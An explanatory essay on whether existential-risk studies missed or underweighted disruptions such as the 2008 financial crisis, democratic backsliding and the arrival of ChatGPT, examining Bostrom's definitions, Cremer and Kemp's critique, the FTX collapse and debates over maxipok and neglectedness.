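# Major disruptions that existential-risk researchers missed or underweighted

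## The field and what counts as a miss

Existential-risk studies is a small field that researches threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence that escapes human control. It took shape in the early 2000s, and for most of the time since, its best-known center was an institute at Oxford. Over the same two decades, the world went through a global financial crisis, a change in politics that many people attribute to social media, the weakening of democratic institutions by elected governments (democratic backsliding), a Russian invasion of Ukraine that revived fears of war between great powers, and the sudden arrival of advanced AI as a chatbot. Critics say that people who study catastrophe should have foreseen more of this or given it more weight. Whether that criticism is fair depends largely on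 what the field had set out to do and what counts as a miss.

### A short history

Worry about human extinction is older than the field. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. In the early 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled a "nuclear winter", in which soot from burning cities blocks the sun and harvests fail. But these scientists mostly worked on one danger at a time. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) dates the field proper to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom put all such dangers into a single category and asked what each would do to humanity's whole future, where earlier writers had asked mainly about deaths and collapse. He ranked deliberate misuse of self-replicating nanotechnology first among the sudden ways to go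 extinct, all-out nuclear war second and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. He thought it misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent.

Three years later, in 2005, the IT entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million. A small part of the gift paid for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, at first with enough money for a few people for three years, as Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. The institute's early work was mostly on the ethics of human enhancement, with catastrophe second. The work on catastrophe produced the field's first big survey, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković. It came out on 3 July 2008, according to the institute's page for the book, about ten weeks before the American investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt.

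Effective altruism, the movement for doing the most good with given resources, brought the field serious money. In 2009 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and William MacAskill, then a graduate student, began work that led to Giving What We Can, a charity whose members pledge a tenth of their income. The movement focused first on global poverty. Some members then reasoned that most people who will ever live have yet to be born, so preventing extinction might do more good than anything else. They also chose causes partly by neglectedness, meaning how little work a problem already receives. Beard and Torres credit the movement with helping to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (2012) and the Future of Life Institute (2014). They think that by about 2020 a large portion of the field's scholars, maybe a significant majority, were effective altruists. The grant-maker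 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, became the Oxford institute's biggest donor.

Ord's book *The Precipice*, published in March 2020, brought the subject to a popular audience. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which Ord has advised, gave his headline estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century in its interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. By then Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was already in trouble with its host, the Faculty of Philosophy, which froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. On its farewell page, it pointed to AI laboratories, government agencies and non-profits that now work on its old questions.

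The field has changed over time, so a criticism that fits its work from 2008 may not fit its work from 2018. Beard and Torres describe three overlapping waves. The first grew out of transhumanism (the project of using technology to transcend human biology), the second came with effective altruism, and the more recent third looks less at single triggers and more at how fragile societies already are. Many scholars moved between the waves.

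### What the terms cover

The literature still relies on Bostrom's 2002 definition. He sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and called only those that are both global and terminal *existential risks*. Such a risk threatens either to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or to permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Examples include a doomsday virus and a world government that could never be overthrown and that halted all progress, even if nobody died as a result.

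Bostrom classed economic recessions, "even major ones", as global but endurable risks, along with a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years. He called the last two extremely horrible but did not count them as existential risks, because humanity could eventually recover. He described even the worst disasters of the past as "mere ripples" from the standpoint of the species. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this sets the threshold unnecessarily high.

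*Global catastrophic risk* is a wider and deliberately vaguer term that includes existential risks as an especially severe subset. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, use it loosely for anything that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. By their account, an event that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion is too small to qualify, while one that kills 10 million or costs $10 trillion, such as an influenza pandemic, qualifies even if some region escapes unharmed. They don't set an exact threshold between the two.

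A *risk factor* is a condition that raises existential risk without being a direct cause of extinction or collapse. Ord took the idea from public health, where researchers sort illness by disease but also ask how much of it would disappear if nobody smoked. His main example is *great-power war*, direct war between the militarily strongest states. He asks how far total existential risk would fall if there were no chance of such a war this century. The war might leave most people alive and still raise existential risk through arms races, reckless weapons research or the end of cooperation on other dangers.

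Many historically important events come nowhere near ending civilisation. Here, a *mid-severity disruption* means such an event that harms many countries for years. The 2008 financial crisis is the clearest example. The class overlaps with global catastrophic risk. The world economy was producing roughly $60 trillion a year in 2008, so four years of output 4 per cent below trend would cost nearly $10 trillion, about where Bostrom and Cirkovic set their upper marker. This is a rough calculation, not an estimate of what the crisis cost, but it shows that a defender of the field cannot dismiss a financial crisis as too small to have belonged in the 2008 book.

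### Three kinds of miss

"The field missed it" can mean that nobody in the field described the event or anything much like it in advance (*not foreseen*), that someone named the danger but the field gave it little weight (*foreseen but discounted*), or that the field began work only when the event was already under way (*taken up late*). More imagination might prevent the first kind of miss, but it would not help when the field already knew of the danger and judged it unimportant.

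| Case | Dates | Provisional kind | Reason for the placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis | 2007–2009; Lehman Brothers fails 15 September 2008 | Foreseen but discounted | Bostrom and Cirkovic list economic collapse as a candidate catastrophe; their book has no chapter on it |
| Social media's political effects | From about 2010; prominent from 2016 | Not foreseen | No entry in Bostrom's 2002 lists or among the 2008 chapters |
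| Democratic backsliding | Gathering from about 2010 | Taken up late | A 2008 chapter covers totalitarianism, none covers slow erosion by elected leaders; interest in social fragility came with the third wave |
| Great-power war | Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, 24 February 2022 | Foreseen but discounted | Nuclear war is on every list; conventional war between large states gets only passing treatment in 2008 |
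| Advanced AI as a chatbot | ChatGPT appears 30 November 2022 | Not foreseen | Dangerous AI is central from 2002 on; the form it took is the surprise |

These placings rely heavily on the 2002 paper and the 2008 book, and an overlooked article or blog post from the right year could change one. The Ukraine row is about how much weight the field gave to the prospect of great-power war before 2022. The invasion itself was not such a war, since Russia and the United States did not fight each other directly. On AI, the field can claim it was early on the issue it cared about most, though it may have missed how the technology would reach the public.

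The financial crisis seems to have been "discounted" rather than "unseen". The editors' 2008 introduction cites a World Economic Forum survey in which business leaders, economists and academics gave a collapse in asset prices a 10 to 20 per cent chance within ten years and a cost above $1 trillion. But the editors also warned that the number of pages they gave a risk did not indicate how seriously they took it, and they conceded in a footnote that a better-balanced book would have given large-scale conventional war its own chapter.

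### When a miss counts against the field

Every field misses most of what happens, and a miss doesn't count against a field when the event was outside its subject. Four questions determine which misses count against existential-risk studies.

1. Was the event foreseeable at the time?
2. Did it fall within the field's stated subject?
3. Did it change existential risk?
4. Would earlier attention have changed what anyone did?

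It is hard to establish whether an event was foreseeable because of hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was easier to foresee than it was. (The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses this bias in his chapter of the 2008 book.) Finding one person who predicted the event proves little, since someone predicts a crash every year. A fairer test is whether the evidence available at the time pointed to this danger more strongly than to the many others that never arrived. The field's own claims of foresight have to meet the same standard. Bostrom sensibly included an entry called "something unforeseen" in each of his four lists of existential disasters, but it can't count as a prediction, because then the field could never miss anything.

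Whether a disruption falls within the field's stated subject depends on which document defines the field. Bostrom's founding 2002 paper excludes recessions and conventional wars, for a reason he gave in advance. The definition in the 2008 book explicitly includes economic collapse and worldwide tyranny. *Democratising Risk* (2021), by Cremer and Kemp, who worked at the Oxford and Cambridge centres respectively, also describes the field as aiming to identify both existential and catastrophic risks. The 2002 paper therefore firmly supports the claim that financial crises were never the field's business, but that claim is much weaker under the 2008 definition.

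The field should care most about whether an event changed existential risk, but the evidence on that question is poor. If we take Ord's one in six at face value and some disruption raised it by one part in a hundred, the total would go from about 16.7 to 16.8 per cent, a change no one could detect. Yet if the catastrophe were extinction, then with eight billion people alive that increase would amount to an expected loss of some 13 million lives, before counting any future generations. So a mid-severity disruption could matter a great deal on the field's own terms without changing anybody's estimate. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* argues that existential outcomes may well come from such sources, through the interaction of social, cultural and natural processes that look unremarkable one by one. Bostrom and Cirkovic made a similar point in 2008, observing that much of the harm from many kinds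 of disaster comes from second-order effects on social order. But if a plausible story is enough, almost any large event can be said to have changed existential risk. A critic needs to explain how the disruption would make catastrophe more likely, and give some reason to think it would not make catastrophe less likely instead.

It also matters whether the field's attention would have made a practical difference. In 2008 the Oxford institute had a handful of researchers, while central banks, finance ministries and university economics departments had thousands of people whose job was to watch the financial system. One more paper from Oxford is unlikely to have changed much. Later cases may differ, because the field had gained an audience by 2022. Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee in 2015, Boris Johnson quoted Ord to the General Assembly in 2021 when he was Britain's prime minister,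 and former staff of the institute went on to senior posts in AI laboratories. Any attention the field gave to a new subject would also have left less for others, such as pandemics, and a judgment about what it missed should take that into account.

A miss counts most when all four answers are yes. An event that fell outside the field's stated subject but still raised existential risk is harder to judge. The field's forecasts may have been good within that subject, and the mistake was to define the subject too narrowly.

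There are three broad, competing explanations for the misses. The first is that they share a cause. The leading candidate is what Cremer and Kemp call the "techno-utopian approach", which means measuring disasters by the vast future value they would destroy. The second is that the misses follow from defensible priorities, because a small field whose main aim is to avoid existential catastrophe should leave lesser and better-staffed problems to others. The third is that the misses are ordinary forecasting failures that most experts in most fields also made about the same events.

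## The argument that the misses share a cause

The argument draws mainly on Cremer and Kemp's paper, although they didn't write it to explain any particular miss. They released it in December 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and before ChatGPT, and they discuss neither the 2008 crisis nor social media. But their criticisms fit together into a reason to expect such misses:

1. The field defines its subject by lost future value. On that scale a disaster from which humanity recovers costs almost nothing, however many people it ruins, so researchers have little reason to study it.
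2. The field ranks threats by probabilities that nobody can check. Where data are scarce, a researcher is free to imagine a complete route to extinction. Where data are plentiful, the evidence limits the story. The ranking therefore favours hypothetical technologies over familiar troubles.
3. Researchers mostly study hazards one at a time and pay less attention to what makes societies easy to hurt, which is where political and economic disruptions tend to begin.
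4. The field's members have similar backgrounds and depend on the same few funders. Few of them are well placed to notice a gap, and those who do notice have reasons to keep quiet.
5. The field will therefore overlook political and economic disruptions repeatedly, and more often than it overlooks other things.

The definition of existential risk would explain why the field discounts dangers it already knows about, its focus on hazards would explain why it fails to imagine others, and its narrow membership would explain why nobody corrects either mistake. The argument is weakest where it connects giving an event little weight with failing to foresee it, because a researcher could expect a banking crash next year and still consider it outside the field's scope.

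### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp say the techno-utopian approach combines three moral positions: transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism is the view that we should maximise total well-being, including that of people who don't exist yet. Strong longtermism is the view that, at least in some situations, the best choice is the one with the best expected effect on the far future. Together, the three positions lead to the argument that a technologically mature civilisation could contain an enormous amount of value, that failing to reach that state would be an existential catastrophe, and that we therefore have an overwhelming duty to prevent that failure.

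They call this an "ideal type", meaning that individual authors depart from it in places. They still find most of it in the field's best-known books, including Ord's. In May 2021, they counted 1,046 combined citations for Bostrom's two main papers on existential risk and 24 for one of the few papers to propose a different framework.

A calculation of Bostrom's that they quote shows how the approach treats lesser disasters. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that 10^54 people will exist in the future. Now reduce existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, which is one part in 10^20. The expected gain is

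0.01 × 10^54 × 10^−20 = 10^32 lives.

Bostrom's own figure is lower, at 10^20 lives. On either figure, a recession that ruins a hundred million people is negligible by comparison. Bostrom also warned against spending scarce altruistic effort on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy".

Because the approach defines the catastrophe as the failure to reach technological maturity, it also puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress in the same category as extinction by nuclear war next year. Many people would reject that conclusion.

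### Their objections to the definitions and methods

Ord's definition looks more neutral, since he refers only to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then work out what its potential is, in a "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without first defining it. They accept that almost any moral view counts extinction as bad. Beyond extinction, they think, people disagree about which futures are worth protecting, and an abstract definition hides the disagreement. It also doesn't specify how severe, permanent or probable the loss must be, so whether the slow decline of democracy counts as an existential risk depends on who is judging.

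They have a similar complaint about the line between existential risks and merely catastrophic ones. Drawing it requires knowing which disasters humanity would recover from, and economists struggle to forecast national income even a year ahead. They describe Ord's idea of risk factors as more moderate than Bostrom's scheme, but say he still gives priority to "direct" risks. In practice, they argue, a risk looks direct when someone can tell a story in which it kills everybody, and researchers who look for the one hazard that could do this end up "writing science fiction". Their main example is AI, which the field ranked above climate change on much less data. That example now looks weaker, because within a year AI had become a subject of general public concern, and a method that relied more on existing data might have taken it up later.

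Their objection to hazard-by-hazard research is the one that bears most directly on the misses. Climate scientists and disaster researchers divide risk into the *hazard* (what might happen), *exposure* (who is in its way), *vulnerability* (how easily they come to harm) and *response* (what people do about it, which may make things worse). Most texts on existential risk cover only the hazard. Suppose governments cooled the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles alone might not threaten a global catastrophe. But if a war or a solar flare stopped the spraying for long enough, the warming they had masked would return very fast. Someone who studied the spraying and the war separately would miss the danger. (Other researchers have developed this point into theories of accumulating and cascading risk.)

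Cremer and Kemp would ask how much an event would raise the overall likelihood of extinction, given the state of the world, and by what plausible routes, instead of asking whether it is an existential risk. A financial crisis could qualify under that test, but so could a great many other events. Cremer and Kemp call for an evidence-based and repeatable way of setting priorities but don't supply one.

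Cremer and Kemp also accuse the field of technological determinism, the belief that technology advances regardless of what people decide. Researchers who think a dangerous invention is inevitable will ask how to make it safer or how to get a protective one first, and will have less reason to study the companies, governments and rivalries that produce it. As a counterexample, Cremer and Kemp point to military weather modification, which the United States tried in the Vietnam War. Research seems to have shrunk after a 1976 treaty prohibited the practice.

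### Which claims are about foresight

Cremer and Kemp devote a large part of their paper to whether the field has the right to speak for humanity and whether its warnings could help governments justify mass surveillance or permanent emergency powers. These are serious charges, but they could all be true even if the field's forecasts were perfect.

| Claim | Mainly concerns | Bearing on the misses |
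|---|---|---|
| The definitions rest on lost future value | Values | Indirect: they draw attention away from harms that humanity would survive |
| Nobody can check the probabilities | Foresight | Direct: the ranking of threats may be wrong |
| Researchers study hazards more than vulnerability | Foresight | Direct: social causes go unexamined |
| Researchers treat technology as unstoppable | Foresight and policy | Partial: political drivers get less study |
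| Most people don't share the field's ethics | Legitimacy | None |
| Fear of extinction can serve as an excuse for repression | Safety of the field's advice | None |
| A more varied field would predict better | Foresight | Direct, if true |

Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unrepresentative moral view may still be correct, and the same is true of forecasts. They base their claim that variety improves accuracy on work by Hong and Page, who modelled groups of problem-solvers and found that a varied group can outperform one whose members are individually more able. This supports the claim less than it seems to, because the agents in such a model already know what problem they are solving, while the charge against the field is that it didn't notice which problems were coming. It would take separate evidence to show that the field's mix of staff and disciplines kept it from predicting any of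 them.

"Democratising Risk" proposes splitting the field's work into four inquiries: the ethics of extinction, the ethics of different kinds of society, the causes of global catastrophe, and the causes of extinction. Researchers could then study the last two scientifically without first settling what the future is for. The paper recommends that researchers state their moral and factual assumptions, adopt methods from climate science and disaster research, and recruit people who think differently. It would also put policy recommendations to citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts and deliberate before reaching a view. In the accompanying forum post, Cremer went further and called for breaking up the big funding bodies, protecting whistle-blowers, funding critical work and giving the wider community some control over grants.

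### Replies to Cremer and Kemp

The post drew a long debate among effective altruists. Critics often complained that the paper covered too much and asserted problems, with a citation or two, without arguing for them. They singled out the paper's treatment of *differential technological development*, the policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp had written that it was unclear why this should work better than bans, without presenting the opposing case. Cremer and Kemp replied that they were listing open questions, and that nobody expects the field's standard texts to rebut every possible objection.

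Other readers said Cremer and Kemp had misread Bostrom. In his paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", he argues that extreme surveillance might be needed *if* technological progress makes the destruction of civilisation very likely by default, and he discusses at length how such surveillance could go wrong. Cremer and Kemp replied that he had published in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and that what matters is how powerful readers interpret the paper. That is a fair point about the risks of publishing, but it has no bearing on Bostrom's ability to foresee events.

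The most important reply here is that the field's priorities don't depend on techno-utopian ethics. One commenter on Cremer and Kemp's post imagined somebody who wants eight billion ordinary humans to keep living on Earth for 100,000 years and who values each future generation at 1 per cent of the present one. The commenter argued that, for many practical purposes, this person would make the same decisions as a techno-utopian. The arithmetic partly supports that. With lifespans of 80 years, 100,000 years holds 1,250 generations, or ten trillion people. At 1 per cent each, they count as 100 billion, about twelve times the number of people now alive, so preventing extinction remains very important.

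But the same arithmetic gives smaller disasters much more weight than Bostrom's does. For this person, a catastrophe that kills 80 million people is as bad as an increase in extinction risk of about 0.07 of a percentage point. That is small but not negligible, and a cheap way of preventing such a catastrophe could easily be the better use of money. So a modest concern for the future is enough to justify working to prevent extinction, but ignoring nearly everything else is justified only with numbers closer to Bostrom's. The critics' premise about lost future value holds in that narrower form.

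Critics of the paper also argued that the small number of people who share the field's outlook is poor evidence against it, since most people once held abhorrent views about women, animals and other races. Others answered that the great majority of minority views are wrong too, and that a small group should study how similar groups went astray. That is good advice, but it doesn't identify which mistakes this group has made.

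The sharpest objection on funding came from a commenter who had spent much of the thread defending Cremer and Kemp against other critics. The commenter wrote that democratic methods might suit governance, but using them to award grants would rule out finding neglected causes and hits-based giving, in which a funder backs many long shots in the hope that a few succeed spectacularly. Neglected causes are, almost by definition, ones that most people don't rank as top priorities, and a vote over the budget would reflect those same rankings. Another participant expected that an assembly free to set the budget would sharply cut spending on AI safety, engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

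Defenders of assemblies responded that members hear from experts before they decide, and that nobody has shown that the present allocation is right. The dispute also concerns who owns the money. The podcast Critiques of EA (2023) links to a forum post titled "The EA community does not own its donors' money", which opposes some of Cremer's reforms.

An assembly would probably have cared more than the Oxford institute did about jobs, prices and bad government, the areas where the field is accused of missing disruptions. But public concern about banks tends to peak after a crash, so an assembly in 2006 might well have chosen terrorism instead.

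The premise about self-censorship rests mostly on testimony. Cremer wrote that senior scholars had tried to stop publication because they feared offending funders, and that she didn't know whether the fear was justified. Several funders replied publicly that such criticism would not count against anyone, and some offered to pay for more of it. Even if these assurances are sincere, they may not help much, because researchers who still expect punishment will keep quiet.

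### The collapse of FTX

Eleven months later, the collapse of FTX gave the critics a much more vivid example. The cryptocurrency exchange, run by Sam Bankman-Fried, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. His fortune had paid for the Future Fund, a grant-maker set up that year to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund's staff resigned and its grants stopped.

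In Marginal Revolution's *A simple point about existential risk*, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that hardly anyone associated with the fund had seen the existential risk to the fund itself, "even though they were as close to it as one could possibly be". He was therefore sceptical that they could predict existential risk in general, where the systems are far more complex and distant. He added that many real sources of such risk come down to hubris and human frailty, and that he would rather invest in talent and good institutions than in fine-tuning predictions.

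The argument assumes that people who fail at an easy case will fail at a harder one, which is true only if both cases require the same skill. Defenders said they don't, because the end of a company has little in common with the end of humanity, even if both are called "existential." Detecting fraud requires suspicion and access to the accounts, while judging the danger of an engineered virus requires knowledge of biology. By the same reasoning, a climatologist's failure to foresee a shooting on his own street is no reason to doubt his climate model. Defenders also noted that professional investors with far more money at stake, including the venture capital firm Sequoia and Singapore's state investor Temasek, missed the fraud too.

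The climatologist comparison is a little too generous to the people around the Future Fund, because they claimed to know about large risks in general, not just the climate. A closer parallel would be a climate institute with uninsured headquarters on a flood plain.

The point about investors is strong where the fraud is concerned. If nearly everyone missed it, then missing it says little about anyone in particular. Suppose you think it equally likely that a group is good or bad at spotting trouble in institutions. Suppose too that a good group would have missed FTX eight times in ten and a bad one nineteen times in twenty. After the miss, the chance that the group is a good one falls only from 50 per cent to about 46:

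0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.46.

These inputs are invented, but any inputs on which most good groups would also have failed give a similarly small change.

Investors also missed the fraud at FTX, but that does less to excuse the Future Fund's dependence on the company than its failure to detect the fraud. A large investor could lose its whole stake in FTX and carry on because it had many other investments. The Future Fund relied on one man's fortune, most of it tied to a three-year-old company in an industry known for sudden collapses. Even someone who suspected no crime could see that the money might vanish. Some staff may have seen this and decided to give the money away while it lasted, which would have been defensible. If they never considered the risk, that is a more revealing failure than not detecting the fraud.

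Only a modest version of Cowen's inference therefore survives. FTX is some reason to trust these people less about institutions and the character of their own allies, but hardly any reason to revise their estimates for pandemics or AI. No one has shown that anybody at the fund studied the chance of a collapse and got the number wrong. The question seems not to have come up, which is the kind of failure one would expect if the critics were right. But this is a single case, and the critics picked it after the event. A forum contributor wrote in *If EA community building could be net negative what follows* of being surprised at how little public discussion Cremer's reforms had received since the collapse.

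### What the argument predicts

If the misses share this cause, the field should have missed a larger share of social and political disruptions than of technological and natural ones. The number of misses of each kind isn't enough to show this, because it also depends on how common each kind of disruption is. If eight of ten large disruptions were political, a field that missed half of everything at random would still have about four-fifths of its misses in politics. A list of cases that critics chose because they look like misses can't show the shares by itself, so the comparison also has to include the field's early work on pandemics and AI.

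If the field's definitions and membership explain its misses, better-placed observers should also have seen what it didn't. Economists should have warned of the financial crisis, and political scientists of democratic backsliding, earlier and in more detail than existential-risk researchers at Oxford or Cambridge. If they were equally surprised, the field's definitions and membership aren't needed to explain its surprise. Within the field, writers who study how fragile societies are should have done better than writers who rank hazards.

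How a miss happened is also evidence about its cause. If the critics are right that the misses share a cause, we should find that researchers never mentioned the danger, or mentioned it without examining it. A danger they examined and left to others, for reasons they stated at the time, looks more like a choice of priorities. The chatbot is the hardest case for the critics because the field gave AI more attention than any other subject. If researchers misjudged the form AI would take for purely technical reasons, at least one miss has a different cause.

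## Two defences of the field's record

The critics' explanation has two more innocent rivals: deliberate priorities and ordinary unpredictability.

### Deliberate priorities

The argument for setting smaller disasters aside goes back to the field's founding paper of 2002. In it, Bostrom called history's worst disasters "mere ripples", meaning that they hadn't much changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness and hadn't determined the long-term fate of the species. He also pointed out that such disasters have happened many times, so people have learned to manage them by trial and error. Nobody can learn from extinction that way, which gives a small field some reason to study it first.

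*Endgame Philosophy* criticises the passage as callous and argues that genocide belongs among existential threats, because its perpetrators try to change permanently what kinds of human life can exist. This is an objection to Bostrom's values and definitions. A critic of the field's foresight would instead need to show that a disaster changed humanity's long-term prospects even though humanity survived it.

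In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom turned the thought into a rule called *maxipok*: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. He called it a rule of thumb at best and accepted that there are other moral aims. He also distinguished it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Some chance of existential catastrophe always remains, so a follower of maximin would have to assume that the end is coming and enjoy the time left.

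Maxipok gets its force from a sum. Suppose that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, each living about a century. The future then holds

10^9 people × 10^9 years ÷ 100 years per life = 10^16 lives.

Now reduce existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, which is one part in 10^8. The expected gain is

10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives,

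or a hundred million. The Second World War killed perhaps 60 to 80 million people. So a project with this tiny effect on existential risk would do more good than preventing another such war, provided that the war did nothing to humanity's prospects beyond the deaths themselves. This is also the cautious version. It leaves out space settlement and digital minds, which supply the far larger numbers that Cremer and Kemp object to.

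The sum needs some moral assumptions. Bostrom counts two similar lives as worth twice one life, and a life as worth the same whenever it occurs. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead reduces the matter to four questions. He answers that it is important that people exist in the future, that each further period of human flourishing adds no less than the last, that we should not discount future benefits, and that we should maximise expected value even in one-off gambles with high stakes and a low chance of success. He concludes that reducing existential risk is probably the most urgent global priority. Someone who doubts the fourth answer has a reason to keep some money for wars and recessions, whatever the sum comes to.

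### Do smaller disasters leave the future unchanged?

The defence is weakest in its proviso about the war. The calculation that makes a war's direct harm look small also makes its side effects look enormous. If 10^16 lives are at stake, a war or slump that raises existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point does as much harm as killing a hundred million people. Bostrom accepted this. He wrote that even if you saved a billion lives, the indirect effect on existential risk would almost certainly outweigh the direct benefit, and that this effect could raise or lower the risk. To outweigh a billion lives, the change in risk only has to exceed one hundred-thousandth of a percentage point.

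So under maxipok, a researcher can ignore a banking crisis only after judging that it affects existential risk less than the alternatives do. Bostrom's own recommendations give a reason to expect some effect, since he thought humanity would need collective wisdom and a strong, globally coordinated response to the dangers of this century. Governments that are hostile to each other or short of money will presumably find that harder. The defender's best answer is that nobody knows whether a crisis raises or lowers existential risk, since a slump might weaken cooperation but might also slow a dangerous technology. That is true, but the uncertainty is as good a reason to study the question as to ignore it.

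History supports the "ripples" claim less well than it seems to. The two world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust are barely visible on Bostrom's graph of world population over a century, but the invention of the atomic bomb doesn't show on it either. Bostrom himself says there were probably no significant existential risks before the mid-twentieth century, except for a comet or asteroid impact. The bomb ended that period, and it came out of a crash programme during the Second World War. Somebody might have built one in peacetime a few years later. Still, at least one of the ripples, the Second World War, seems to have changed humanity's long-term prospects by producing the bomb, an effect that death tolls don't measure.

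A more recent objection comes from inside effective altruism. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi work with Forethought, a research organisation. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, accept that the far future matters enormously and still reject maxipok. They split the value of any action *x* into two parts, by comparison with a baseline *b* in which someone wastes the resources:

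(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b).

P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The first part is the action's effect on survival, broadly understood. The second part, which a follower of maxipok leaves out, is the action's effect on how good the future is if humanity survives.

They give an example in which it can't be left out. Terrorists are about to gain weapons that could kill everyone, and the chance that they will do so this century is 1 per cent. A strong world government would cut that to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5 per cent less valuable for good. If we set the value of the future without that government at 1, the sum is

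(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04.

A follower of maxipok would set up the government anyway.

Bostrom could avoid this result if futures came in only two kinds, very good and nearly worthless, with little in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption *Dichotomy*, and they quote Bostrom as saying that the concept of existential risk is less useful if it fails. They consider three reasons to believe it:

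- Any decent civilisation might drift towards the best possible one. They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might take care never to learn it.
- Goodness might have a ceiling that most surviving societies would get close to. But suffering doesn't seem to have a floor, so bad futures could still differ enormously from each other.
- The best use of resources might be thousands of times better than any ordinary use, so that a future which misses it is worth almost nothing by comparison. They are agnostic about this.

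They argue that even if the best uses are that much better, different groups could end up controlling different shares of the universe, and its total value would depend on how much each group controlled.

The remaining possibility is that the effects of anything short of catastrophe fade over time. MacAskill and Assadi think *lock-in*, a state of affairs that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave, is at least as likely this century as extinction. Artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) might enforce a constitution for ever, since software can copy itself exactly and check itself against backups. They describe a dictator who secures power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and is still in office when such AI arrives. They also list whether today's most powerful countries remain democratic among the things that might have permanent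 effects. Bostrom's 2013 chart puts "ephemeral global tyranny" below the line for existential risk, but people living in the early years of a tyranny can't tell whether it will be ephemeral.

In online discussion of the paper, some readers replied that a rule of thumb can't be false. They said we should ask how often maxipok gives good advice compared with other rules, whereas MacAskill and Assadi had tested a much stricter claim, that in the highest-stakes decisions any action that is nearly the best overall must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. Others defended a weaker version of Dichotomy, arguing that most of the arrangements humanity could lock in by mistake would destroy more than nine-tenths of the future's value and would therefore count as existential catastrophes themselves. Some also worried that rival governments might agree not to end the world but would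 never agree on which institutions to make permanent.

These replies defend maxipok better than they defend the field's record. A rule of thumb has exceptions, and someone has to look for them. If a locked-in authoritarian world would be an existential catastrophe, then the way democracies fail was part of the field's subject all along. The objection was also available before 2026. MacAskill and Assadi cite a 2013 essay in which Beckstead proposed an adjustment to Bostrom's argument, and a reply by Bostrom from the same year.

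Their argument applies strongly to democratic backsliding, provided that general AI arrives while the backsliding governments are still in power, but much less to a four-year recession, unless the recession changes who governs. Their estimate of the chance of lock-in is also a judgment based on very little data, the same weakness that Cremer and Kemp criticise in the field's other numbers.

### The argument from neglectedness

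A researcher could think that finance and democracy matter for existential risk and still leave them to others. Bostrom argued in 2013 that the study of extinction was badly neglected. *Endgame Philosophy* recounts that he searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, and found about 900 on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on "human extinction". Meanwhile, there were already thousands of economists and political scientists.

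The reasoning depends on diminishing returns. In a common simple model, each doubling of the number of researchers brings the same gain, so the value of one more researcher is inversely proportional to the number already working. If two subjects are equally important and one has ten researchers while the other has ten thousand, a newcomer does a thousand times as much good in the first. With numbers like these, a philosopher at Oxford in 2006 would have done far more good by studying existential risk than by studying mortgage bonds.

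However, head counts depend on which work you include. *Endgame Philosophy* repeated the Scopus search in March 2020 and found about 100 papers on human extinction and 2,103 on dung beetles, but also 7,166 on genocide. In another database, JSTOR, it found 66,809 results for "human extinction". That figure is hard to believe, since it's about one and a half times the JSTOR figure for genocide, and the search probably picked up many articles that merely contain both words. But the paper is right that large literatures on nuclear war and pandemics existed under other names. A large field can also leave a question almost completely neglected. Thousands of economists studied banks in 2006, but it was probably nobody's job to ask whether a banking crisis could make nuclear war or a reckless race for new weapons more likely.

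Neglectedness is also a guide for the next researcher, and it can mislead a whole community that follows it together. Take two subjects with ten researchers each, and suppose that the first is one and a half times as important as the second. The next person should clearly choose the first. If a hundred people reason this way from the same figures, the first subject ends up with 110 researchers and the second still has ten, at which point a newcomer would do about seven times as much good in the second. The best division of the hundred would have been 62 and 38. (The numbers are invented, and real people do notice when a subject gets crowded. But they notice late, and they tend to go where their friends and funders already are.)

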